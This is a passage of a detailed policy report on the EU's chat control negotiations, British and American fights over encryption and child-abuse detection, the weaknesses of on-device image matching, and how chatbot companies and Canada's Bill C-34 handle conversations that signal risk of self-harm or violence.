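Parliament roughly followed the suggestion of the Council's lawyers. Its civil liberties committee adopted a report on 14 November 2023, and the full Parliament confirmed it as the negotiating position eight days later. The report kept compulsory detection, but a judge would have to approve a search of specific users or groups, based on reasonable suspicion.

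The Council of the EU (2026) described a more detailed design in an April note. An order goes first to the company that decides how the data is used. Authorities can send it to a firm that stores the data only if they can't identify that company or if approaching it would harm an investigation. The order must explain the right to appeal to a court. The orders still don't cover grooming, but the Commission must assess within three years whether to add it.

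In effect, this is a wiretap warrant for abuse images. It would have suited the Bergisch Gladbach investigation well, because police who had identified one member of a chat group could have asked to search the others' messages. But it would do little for a child whose abuser sends pictures privately and has never attracted attention.

As a partial answer, Parliament proposes that the planned EU Centre, which would also receive companies' reports, search publicly accessible parts of the internet on its own initiative. Images found there could give a judge the necessary grounds for suspicion, but they would not reveal abusers who never post in public.

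A second difficulty is how strong a user's link to abuse must be for an order to cover them. The member states' negotiators avoid the word "suspects", and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June note, leaves the definition of the users concerned to further technical work. A loose definition, such as one covering every subscriber to a channel where one illegal image appeared, could extend the orders to many people.

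### The Council gives up compulsion

EU governments took three and a half years to agree on a common position, and they did so by dropping the core of the Commission's proposal, compulsory scanning orders. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, first tried to keep the orders. Germany then ruled out scanning without suspicion, and Denmark could not win a large enough majority.

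On 5 November 2025 the member states' ambassadors agreed to remove the orders and make voluntary scanning permanent instead. According to *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), a translation of a leaked German account of the session, the chair told the ambassadors he had hoped for more than the text he was proposing, which he thought weakened the position of the police and with it the protection of children.

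The Council adopted the position on 26 November. It kept most of the proposal's structure, including risk assessments, removal orders and the EU Centre, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* notes. Italy's reservations were the opposite of the chair's. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Italy recalled that Parliament and the Council had put a time limit on scanning in 2021 because it was so invasive, and objected that the Council was now making the same scanning permanent without proper counterweights.

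Magnus Brunner, the home affairs commissioner, told Parliament's civil liberties committee on 4 December 2025 that the Council's text disappointed him and that he preferred Parliament's. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, this was because the Council now provided only for voluntary detection. Although Parliament had done the most to resist mass scanning, it was the only one of the two legislators still willing to require any detection.

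### Permission or pressure?

The law in force in December 2026 permits scanning but does not require it. The dispute over hidden pressure to scan concerns the risk duties in the permanent law.

Critics argued that the November 2025 text would compel scanning indirectly. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the campaigning writer Ken Macon, who argued that the text rewards or penalises services according to whether they scan, so that monitoring becomes a business expectation. Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and a persistent opponent of the law, criticised another risk measure, which he said would bar under-17s from apps with chat functions, from WhatsApp to online games, unless the apps met strict conditions. He called this "digital house arrest" for teenagers.

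Supporters can point out that the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes similar duties, making the largest platforms assess and reduce risks without telling them how. The negotiators have provisionally agreed to align the new rules with that act. By June 2026 the Council's chair was also ready to drop the scheme for sorting services into risk categories, and to limit risk assessments to services that target children or that abusers already use.

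Those changes remove much of what Macon objected to, because far fewer companies would have to justify refusing to scan. Age checks remain a source of pressure because the Council wants them compulsory for messaging services with a risk of grooming, though Parliament would leave them optional.

### How a rejected law came back

With the permanent law stalled and the temporary one running out, the Commission proposed on 19 December 2025 to extend the temporary law by two years, and the governments agreed in January. Parliament wanted a much narrower permission. Talks on 12 and 16 March failed, and the full Parliament voted on the extension on 26 March. According to Breyer, whom Tsai also quotes, members first refused by a single vote to allow automated assessment of unknown material. They then rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228. The 311 may include members who thought the remaining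 permission too weak as well as members who wanted none.

The Interim Regulation lapsed on 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would keep scanning, although without the regulation's exemption they were exposed to complaints that they were breaking the ePrivacy rules. Meta, then called Facebook, had chosen to stop scanning in 2020. Cyprus, which chaired the Council until the end of June, described the legal gap as a danger to children and looked for a way to close it.

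The European Parliament's voting rules differ between the two readings of an EU law. At first reading, Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast. If it rejects a proposal, the Council can still adopt its own position and send it to Parliament for a second reading. Parliament then normally has three months to act, and it can reject or amend the Council's text only with a majority of all its members, which means 361 of 720. If it does neither, the Council's text becomes law. Members who abstain or are absent therefore help the Council's text pass, even if they oppose it.

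On 18 June, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told the heads of government that it was time to move forward with the proposal and seek agreement at second reading. The June note from the Council's chair acknowledged that adopting a position after Parliament had rejected the proposal would be "without precedent in the present circumstances".

Officials could not extend the old law because it had already expired, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2026) explains, so they turned its entire text into a new, self-standing regulation. The Council adopted its position on 2 July.

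A week later, on 9 July, Parliament voted 314 to 276 for a motion to reject the Council's text, but the motion failed because it needed 361 votes. Some 130 members abstained or did not vote. On the same day, members adopted an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. Amendments at second reading also need 361 votes, so protecting encryption evidently had more support than opposing scanning altogether.

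The Council accepted the amendment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU fills legal gap on child-abuse material* (2026), and Regulation 2026/1881 now runs until 3 April 2028. In a statement published by the Council of the EU, France welcomed the return of scanning but expressed strong concern about the encryption clause, whose wording it considered very broad.

Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, calls Metsola's part in this a political manoeuvre. It was lawful, and the 361-vote rule applies to every law that reaches a second reading. But most of the members who voted for or against the permission now in force wanted to reject it, so ministers who cite the July vote as Parliament's endorsement of scanning are overstating its support.

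### Where the talks stand

The permanent law is still in trilogue, the talks in which the Commission, Council and Parliament merge their versions into one text. In June, Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the central dispute as whether services may voluntarily scan all users or must scan suspicious ones.

The negotiators have provisionally agreed on reporting duties, penalties and nearly everything about the EU Centre, including a rule that Europol gets personal data only on a justified request in each case. But the sixth political trilogue, on 29 September, again ended without a deal on private chats, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, credited public pressure and Parliament's firmness with stopping a "dirty deal".

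A confidential cable of 18 November from Germany's mission to the EU gives the fullest account of the governments' positions. The French outlet Contexte obtained it, and netzpolitik.org published it. The governments disagree about what companies should be allowed to look for. At least nine want the full range, including grooming, and France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line. Several other states would allow scanning only for known and new abuse images, and some only for known ones.

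| | Council | Parliament | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known material | Providers may search all users' unencrypted messages | Search of specific users only | Orders covering a whole service in its 2022 proposal; now also backs permanent voluntary scanning |
| New material | Most of the states on record would allow it | No | Included in the 2022 orders |
| Grooming | At least nine states insist on it; others would leave it out | No, with a review within three years | Included in the 2022 orders |
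| Judicial approval | None for voluntary searches | Required before any search | A court or independent authority approves each order against a service |

In June the Council's chair had offered a compromise that combined voluntary and ordered searches. Providers could search private content on their own initiative, but would have to notify the EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend the searches. Authorities could also order searches of specific users. Parliament remained very critical of the voluntary searches, even for known images.

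The Council and Parliament also disagree about which parts of the law should apply first. The Council would let providers begin their own searches at once, but would wait four years to apply some of the rules on the EU Centre and on victims' rights to information and assistance. Parliament wants those rules in force after nine months. The Council's priorities are hard to justify in a law that both sides defend in the name of victims, although a new agency takes time to build.

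Abuse cases still come up in these meetings. In the cable, Spain's representative argued for scanning by reporting that Spanish civil society groups had found more than 1,000 videos of child sexual abuse on TikTok. The finding is shocking, but those groups had no access to private messages, so TikTok could also have found the videos without searching anybody's chats. Under the compromise the Council's chair proposed in June, such searches of public content would need no specific legal basis. More relevantly, the Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching on a large scale across the EU.

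The cable also blames Parliament's negotiators. Javier Zarzalejos, the Spanish conservative who leads for Parliament, had reached compromises with the Council, but the other political groups' negotiators would not support them. Ireland, which has chaired the Council since July, was therefore considering bypassing those negotiators and approaching the group leaders directly. According to Contexte, the Irish denied having contacted the leaders.

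Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, told Rudl that Parliament is refusing to yield because any text that allows mass surveillance is unlawful and would fail in court. The Council's lawyers raised essentially the same objection in 2023, but it is now directed at voluntary scanning. The objection is less certain to hold there because no authority orders the search, but in their own recitals the legislators describe permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of all users as an interference with the confidentiality of communications.

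The ambassadors met again on 2 December to discuss a new mandate. Just before the meeting, nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" unless the negotiators agreed without delay.

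Germany's governing coalition is divided. Campaigners wrote to the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, to remind her of Berlin's 2025 promise, because they believe the interior ministry now backs voluntary scanning of people not under suspicion. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, told Reuter that mass surveillance is still incompatible with the rule of law when providers carry it out voluntarily. He would allow searches only for known material, on a judge's order and against named suspects, and wants lawyers' communications protected.

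The next trilogue is due on 8 December, and the Irish hope to conclude the talks there. The Foundation's case for urgency is stronger for the new duties and the EU Centre than for scanning itself, because companies may go on searching unencrypted messages under the Interim Regulation until 3 April 2028 even if the talks fail.

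## What part has child safety played in the fights over encryption?

The EU's temporary law does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. In Britain and the United States, officials have targeted the encryption itself, usually citing child abuse in public. Courts and parliaments have rarely ordered a company to stop encrypting. Users have lost encryption mainly when a company withdrew it, as Apple did with British backups in 2025 and Meta did with Instagram messages in 2026.

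### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

No law required Apple to search its customers' photos, and it did little searching before 2021. In 2020 it sent NCMEC 265 reports, while Facebook sent more than 20 million. That year an Apple anti-fraud executive told a colleague that the company ran the greatest platform for distributing child pornography. The message surfaced in an unrelated lawsuit. On 5 August 2021 Apple announced its on-device check of iCloud photos, for US customers only.

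Apple's design included several safeguards. It would use only hashes listed by at least two child-safety organisations working under different governments. When a user backed up a photo, the phone would compute its hash with a program called NeuralHash and attach an encrypted packet containing the result and a small copy of the picture. Neither the phone nor its owner would learn whether the photo matched. Each match would give Apple one share of a key, and Apple would need about 30 shares to open the matching packets. Employees would then look at those pictures and, if they saw abuse, close the account and tell NCMEC. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

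Apple's plan is still the best support for the claim that matching known images can preserve privacy. Apple would have learned nothing about a customer with no matches, whereas companies that match on their servers can read every photo.

Security researchers and civil liberties groups immediately objected to Apple's plan to scan users' photos. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, on the day it announced Advanced Data Protection, an option that end-to-end encrypts most iCloud data. In 2023, its head of user privacy told the Heat Initiative, a group that wanted the plan revived, that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance. Two years earlier, Apple had responded to the concern about surveillance by promising to refuse any government request to expand the scanning.

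Children's advocates have continued to press the issue. The British charity NSPCC found that police in England and Wales had linked Apple's services to 337 abuse-image offences in the year to March 2023, more than the 267 reports Apple made worldwide in 2023. In December 2024 a woman who was photographed being abused as a small child sued Apple on behalf of up to 2,680 victims, arguing that the company had built a way to find such pictures and then chosen not to use it.

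### What a scanner on the phone could look for

A matching program would work equally well on child abuse images, a protest banner or a leaked document. Changing the target takes only a new list. The list contains codes, so the phone's owner can't check what it covers.

Abelson and colleagues' central argument in 2021 was that scanning makes it harder for a company to resist government demands. A company that can't read its users' messages can truthfully tell a government that it has no means of searching them. Once it installs a scanner, it can only refuse, and a law or secret order can overrule the refusal. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton, who had built a prototype of a similar scanner, warned in August 2021 that they had found no good way to stop a government from repurposing it.

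Defenders have offered technical answers. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in 2022 that on-device scanning could be safe if several child-protection organisations in different countries had to approve each list of images to search for. In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer developed cryptographic proofs that would let the public confirm such approval without seeing the images. These measures would make it much harder for a company or a single government to alter the list secretly, but they would do little to stop a parliament from openly widening the law.

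A scanning program can search for more than the images on its list. In 2023, Shubham Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London trained a hashing model that matched images normally and also recognised one chosen person's face, identifying that person about 67 per cent of the time. Anyone auditing such a system would have to examine the model as well as the list.

The second objection is that people can cause errors on purpose. NeuralHash reduces each picture to a 96-bit code, and there are far more possible pictures than codes, so some different pictures must share a code, which is called a collision. Finding a collision is impractical with a cryptographic hash. But a perceptual hash like NeuralHash gives similar pictures similar codes, so someone can change a picture little by little and check whether its code is getting closer to the one they want. In August 2021 a developer extracted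 an early version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and within days others had published pairs of unrelated pictures with identical codes.

Apple replied that the final version would differ and that a second, secret hash on its servers would check each match. This is a fair answer to the fear that somebody could frame an innocent person, because about 30 forged pictures would each have to fool the second hash and a human reviewer as well. It is a weaker answer to the threat of someone who only wants to overwhelm the reviewers with false matches.

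Someone can also evade matching by altering an abuse image slightly until its code moves away from the listed one. Jain, Ana-Maria Creţu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye reported in 2022 that they could do this to more than 99.9 per cent of their test images while keeping the content recognisable. Accepting looser matches would catch the altered copies, but they estimated that a messaging service would then wrongly flag over a billion images a day. Server-side matching has this weakness too, but the company can keep its program private, whereas scanning on the device gives every attacker a copy to test altered images against.

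Finally, the scanner becomes a target. It is software on every phone that can read private material and send some of it out, so a criminal or hostile state that took control of its update system would reach everyone, including people no authority suspects. Abelson and colleagues add that determined abusers would move to other software.

Levy and Robinson have the stronger argument on that last point, because many offenders kept using Facebook even though it scanned for years. The security argument is weaker against a feature that only blurs a picture or warns a child, since nothing leaves the phone.

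### Britain's "accredited technology"

British police often cited the case of David Wilson, a man from Norfolk who posed as teenage girls on Facebook and persuaded boys to send him sexual images. A court jailed him for 25 years in February 2021 for 96 offences against 52 boys. Facebook had noticed boys sending images to a supposed girl's account, and it gave investigators about 250,000 messages. The National Crime Agency warned that encryption would make such evidence unavailable. The case supports that argument unusually well because it involves a specific source of evidence that encryption would remove. But a company can also notice one account writing to many boys without reading the messages.

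In January 2022, a campaign paid for by the Home Office warned that encryption could lead to the loss of 14 million abuse reports a year. Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* then gave the regulator, Ofcom, the power to issue a notice requiring a provider to use "accredited technology" to find abuse content "whether communicated publicly or privately", or to use its "best endeavours" to develop such technology. The second option matters most for encrypted services, where no accepted tool existed. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a skilled person's report, warn the company, and consider matters listed in the Act.

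Signal said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would accept being blocked. In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible. Each side presented his statement as a success, but Parliament left Ofcom's power to require scanning in place.

Ofcom has spent the three years since on preliminary steps. In its *Consultation*, Ofcom explained that it or a body it appoints must first accredit a tool against the government's minimum accuracy standards. On 8 May 2026, it published its guidance on using the power, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026). MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom backed accreditation by audit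 and rejected compulsory independent testing. The government issued the standards on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), where CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

So the only thing still missing is an accredited tool. Researchers dispute the security of such tools as well as their accuracy. A program that identifies abuse images almost perfectly could still give an intruder a way into every phone that runs it. An audit without independent testing may also fail to show how well the program handles deliberate evasion.

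### The secret order to Apple

On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that compels a company to maintain the ability to give authorities access to data. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection. The Record explains that this option keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't open their iCloud accounts even when it receives a lawful request.

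The Home Office's order to Apple covered users worldwide, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) by FIPR, a British think tank on information policy. The law barred Apple from revealing the order, even to the US Congress. Computer Weekly later reported on a court filing, based on "assumed facts", in which the order covered all iCloud data, not only the specially protected part.

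Apple withdrew the option in Britain that same month and went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers. The government asked the judges to keep even the existence of the case secret, but they refused, according to 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025). In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Home Office then issued a replacement demand limited to British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge.

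The dispute is still open. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case before the tribunal, announced on 4 August that Apple had filed a second complaint. The complaint concerns a demand for encrypted iCloud data belonging to users in Britain, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell what part child abuse played in this order, because ministers wouldn't confirm that the order existed and spoke in general terms of terrorism and child sexual abuse. The order does little to help detect abuse. Apple can now open British customers' backups when it receives a warrant, which may help the police once they have a suspect. But Apple gave up on matching photos in 2022, so it sends NCMEC no extra reports.

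### The Strasbourg ruling on weakened encryption

A year before the order became public, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar demand in *Podchasov v. Russia* (13 February 2024), a case brought by a user of the messaging app Telegram. In 2017, Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to hand over whatever was needed to decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Telegram answered that it could not do this without creating a back door that affected everyone who used its encrypted chats. Russian courts fined the company and ordered the app blocked.

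The judges unanimously found a violation of the right to private life. They accepted that the police have good reasons to read suspects' messages, but held that requiring providers to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing them to weaken encryption for all users. They also objected to Russia's rules on storing everyone's messages and giving the security services access to them.

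Britain's worldwide order to Apple looks much like the Russian order in *Podchasov*, and Britain is a party to the same human rights convention. On-device matching is a harder case because it decrypts nothing. Its opponents can still argue that the court was concerned with the effect on people under no suspicion, which is the same whether or not messages are decrypted. *Podchasov* doesn't settle that question, and the case didn't involve children. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the same court found that Finland had failed a 12-year-old boy because its confidentiality rules kept the police from identifying who had placed a sexual advertisement in his name. States therefore also have a duty to make investigation possible.

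### American bills and lawsuits

Members of Congress have approached encryption by trying to make companies easier to sue. The EARN IT Act would have removed part of companies' immunity from lawsuits over abuse material that users share. A Senate committee approved versions in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but none reached a vote of the full Senate. The STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies, passed the same committee in June 2025. Under the bill, offering encryption could not by itself make a company liable, but a court could consider it as evidence. Critics think allowing it as evidence undoes the protection, because a company that fears a jury would be safer not encrypting.

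State attorneys general have also tried to use consumer law to restrict encryption. Meta made encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023. On 20 February 2024, the State of Nevada (2024) asked a court to bar the encryption for users under 18 in the state, within seven days of an order. The motion relied on a statement by NCMEC that encryption without exceptions for abuse material had put millions of children "in grave danger", according to Vumetric's *Nevada sues to deny kids access to Meta's Messenger encryption* (2024).

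Pfefferkorn (2024), in *The Future of End-to-End Encryption May Get Decided This Week in Nevada*, argued that the request would make the state's children more vulnerable. At the hearing in March, Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, gave the example of a teenager who sends an intimate photo to a boyfriend or girlfriend. Encryption can stop a hacker from getting the photo and using it for blackmail. The state's own investigator agreed that predators could use another encrypted service, and Meta testified that Apple's iMessage, encrypted since 2011, reaches more than 80 per cent of young Americans. But the investigator thought Messenger was worse because it is attached to Facebook and Instagram, where an adult can search for children and then move them to a private chat.

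The ruling came more than two years later, in the Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026) of 9 July. Judge Joanna Kishner found it reasonably likely that Meta had misled the public by calling encrypted Messenger safe for minors without disclosing risks it had discussed internally. She barred further misleading claims but refused to order Meta to switch the encryption off, because the law forbids only deception in trade. The state may ask again. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026) omits that refusal. The trial is due in early 2028.

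New Mexico got further, and in March 2026 a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading the public about dangers to children. *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who noted that the state had used Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger as key evidence of harmful design. On that reasoning, any company that adopts encryption gives future plaintiffs evidence against it.

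The judge who then decided on remedies was more cautious. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, he declined to end encryption on Facebook, which few of the state's teenagers use, and found that WhatsApp's benefits for privacy outweighed its risks. He found the main danger in Meta's recommendations. In an internal test in 2019, 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. He therefore forbade Meta to recommend minors to adults they aren't connected with, which doesn't require reading anyone's messages. He also ordered Meta to stop minors from exchanging nude images that break its rules, which only software on the phone could do in an encrypted chat.

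The exception was Instagram, where Meta had already removed encryption and the judge ordered it to stay off for five years. His authority covers only New Mexico accounts, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

In March, while the New Mexico jury was still hearing evidence, Meta announced that it would remove encryption from Instagram messages. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* (2026) reports that Instagram has been able to read users' messages, images and voice notes since 8 May. Meta said that very few people had turned encryption on. Sifaoui (2026) replies in *Built to fail* that low uptake was to be expected, because the option was available only in some regions and users had to find and enable it themselves. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't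 show that the lawsuits were the real reason for the removal.

Child-safety advocates praised Instagram's removal of encryption from direct messages, according to Fine Day Radio's *New Mexico wins $375M verdict against Meta*. In *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* (2026), advocates for victims of domestic violence warned that the change affects survivors' safety because the platform may now have access to their messages. Meta still encrypts WhatsApp and Messenger by default. TikTok doesn't encrypt its messages and has no plans to, Gioino (2026) reports in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*.

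### What investigators lose

The Nevada hearing produced unusually concrete evidence. Meta made more than 27 million reports to NCMEC in 2022, about 85 per cent of the total. According to an internal Meta document, over 90 per cent of the company's proactive enforcement on Messenger concerned child exploitation images, and users seldom reported such images, so encryption would leave "a major blindspot". This is the strongest point on the police's side, because two people trading abuse images have no reason to report each other, so better reporting buttons can't replace the lost detection.

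Meta's answer was to focus on prevention. Davis described about 60 signals, such as an adult sending friend requests to many unconnected children, that Meta uses to restrict or remove accounts without reading messages. She argued that by the time a scanner detects something, the harm has already happened. That is true of a first approach to a child, but much less so of images, which keep circulating and may lead police to a child who is still being abused.

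Nevada's investigator testified that tips from Meta had fallen since December 2023, and the judge noted that nobody had offered another explanation. But the evidence closed in March 2024, when Meta was still introducing default encryption, so it covers only about three months. Over a longer period, national reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of that drop occurred because companies began combining related reports. Counting separate incidents, NCMEC put the 2024 figure at 29.2 million, still about a fifth lower than in 2023.

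WhatsApp, though encrypted, still made about 1.4 million reports in 2023, drawing on unencrypted material such as profile photos and on complaints from users. Losing a report to encryption also doesn't always mean losing a case. The commander of New Mexico's child-exploitation unit testified that most of Meta's tips were "junk" and that about three-quarters required a warrant just to open, because no one at Meta had looked at them. The judge ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse material involving New Mexico users, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). On Messenger, Meta can do that only for images that someone in the chat has reported.

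## What would the proposals on chatbot logs require?

Companies can read the chatbot logs they keep, even when the logs are encrypted, so the debate is about what companies must do with them. A law could require a company to search conversations for signs of danger, respond differently to a user in danger, tell a parent, tell the police, or publish figures. Politicians often describe a bill that does one of these things as if it did another. Some companies were already doing several of them before any law required it.

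### What companies already do

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in the week that Adam Raine's parents sued, sets out a general policy with the same steps that OpenAI had taken with Van Rootselaar's account that June. Software flagged conversations, people reviewed them, and OpenAI could refer users to the police. The company did not refer users who threatened to harm only themselves, citing their privacy, and ChatGPT directed them to a helpline instead.

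There is a reasonable case for treating the two groups differently, because a company can offer help directly to a suicidal user, who is the person at risk, but has no such contact with the intended victim of an attack. But the rule soon became more complicated. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls. According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the company might alert parents to signs of self-harm in a teenager's conversations, and might call the police if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

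Parents cannot read the conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents are alerted only after software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, and that the alert contains only what parents need to keep the teenager safe. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a milder version for adults, described in *OpenAI introduces new ‘Trusted Contact’ safeguard for cases of possible self-harm*. A user names a friend or relative in advance, and if a conversation turns to self-harm, that person receives an automated message suggesting that they check in. The police have no role in this arrangement.

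OpenAI promised changes after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it had already begun one of the most important, loosening its referral criteria. O'Leary said that work began several months before her February letter, which places it before the shooting. Her new promises included a direct contact for Canadian police and a periodic review of the thresholds at which software flags violent conversations. The review could matter more, because those thresholds determine how many conversations a person reads.

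By April, reviewers were looking at each flagged conversation together with the user's earlier behaviour. They could dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI then told the police if it saw an imminent and credible risk to others.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT's replies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. The second change doesn't involve reporting users to anyone, but it still requires software to assess people across several conversations.

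In the same announcement, OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 content requests and disclosed data in 62 of them, and received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in one.

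OpenAI now appears to start more police cases about its users than the police start by asking for their conversations, though the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts. Both numbers are far smaller than the 126,597 reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Hash matching can produce such reports in bulk.

Anthropic, Google and Character.AI have said more about how they help users than about when they would call the police. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that looks for possible suicide risk in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and displays a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. Google warns users of its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers read some conversations, and its general policy allows it to give data to governments in life-threatening emergencies. Before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, it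 began sending parents linked to a child's account a weekly summary of how long the child spent on the service and which characters they talked to, without the conversations.

Companies can change any of these policies at any time. OpenAI's position on teenagers and the police changed within about a month. Canadian privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information without consent in a life-threatening emergency, so OpenAI did not need a new law to report an imminent danger. Ministers who wanted companies to make such reports reliably had to consider requiring them.

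### What Canada's Bill C-34 would do

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wrote after meeting OpenAI's staff in February that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The ministers had threatened legislation, and the government introduced its bill on 10 June.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act, covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and have a large number of users. The government could add smaller ones that it considers dangerous. Under section 51, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that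 is open at that moment and staffed by people.

The duty is to respond to the user. It treats somebody planning a shooting much like somebody thinking of suicide, although the would-be shooter is less likely to want help. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step and said its effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out.

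Under section 12 of the bill, nothing in the law requires a company to search its service proactively for "harmful content". But the bill defines that term as seven kinds of material, including content that incites violence and content that induces a child to self-harm. The list doesn't include a user's own statement that she wants to die. A chatbot can't interrupt such a conversation unless software recognises the statement, so section 51 requires a form of detection that section 12 doesn't clearly exclude. The software could do this inside the conversation without storing a flag or showing a person anything, but the bill doesn't require companies to work that way.

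Section 12 also has an exception for images, under which regulations may require companies to use technology that stops people from uploading material that sexually victimises a child. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties but has no similar exemption for chatbots, so regulators could require a filter for chatbot uploads without requiring one for private messages.

Under the bill, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must issue advisory guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. They concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Read literally, this covers far more conversations than OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk, because it requires only reasonable suspicion of a risk, which need not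 be imminent. The Commission could recommend a stricter threshold, and it must take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

The bill does not require chatbot companies to follow those guidelines. However, section 52 requires them to take any further measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to hurt themselves or others. Its wording would not rule out compulsory reports to the police. Parliament could therefore pass the bill without a duty to report, and regulations could add one later.

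The firmest obligation is to publish a safety plan. The plan each company submits must give its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the agencies that received them. The public version must omit the circumstances of each case. The Government of Canada (2026) told the public that chatbot services would have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting users who intend to harm "themselves or another person". The clause on criteria for notifying the police covers only harm to others, but companies must separately describe how they respond to suicidal users.

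This falls well short of the compulsory reporting threshold that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, had demanded. Under C-34, a company could examine a threat like Van Rootselaar's, again decide not to call the police, and break no express duty to notify them, as long as it met its other obligations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. In effect, the province is asking a court to find that OpenAI already had a duty that the federal bill would not clearly create.

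Other critics think the bill already exposes too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* presents section 51 as a requirement to refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the RCMP. That misdescribes the section, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service and does not mention sending anyone the conversation. The worry about the duty to publish the number of police notifications has more substance. A company that must publish this number, and knows that families will sue after an attack, may find it safer to report doubtful cases, since the bill sets no penalty for reporting too many.

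### Privacy, searches and the bill's progress

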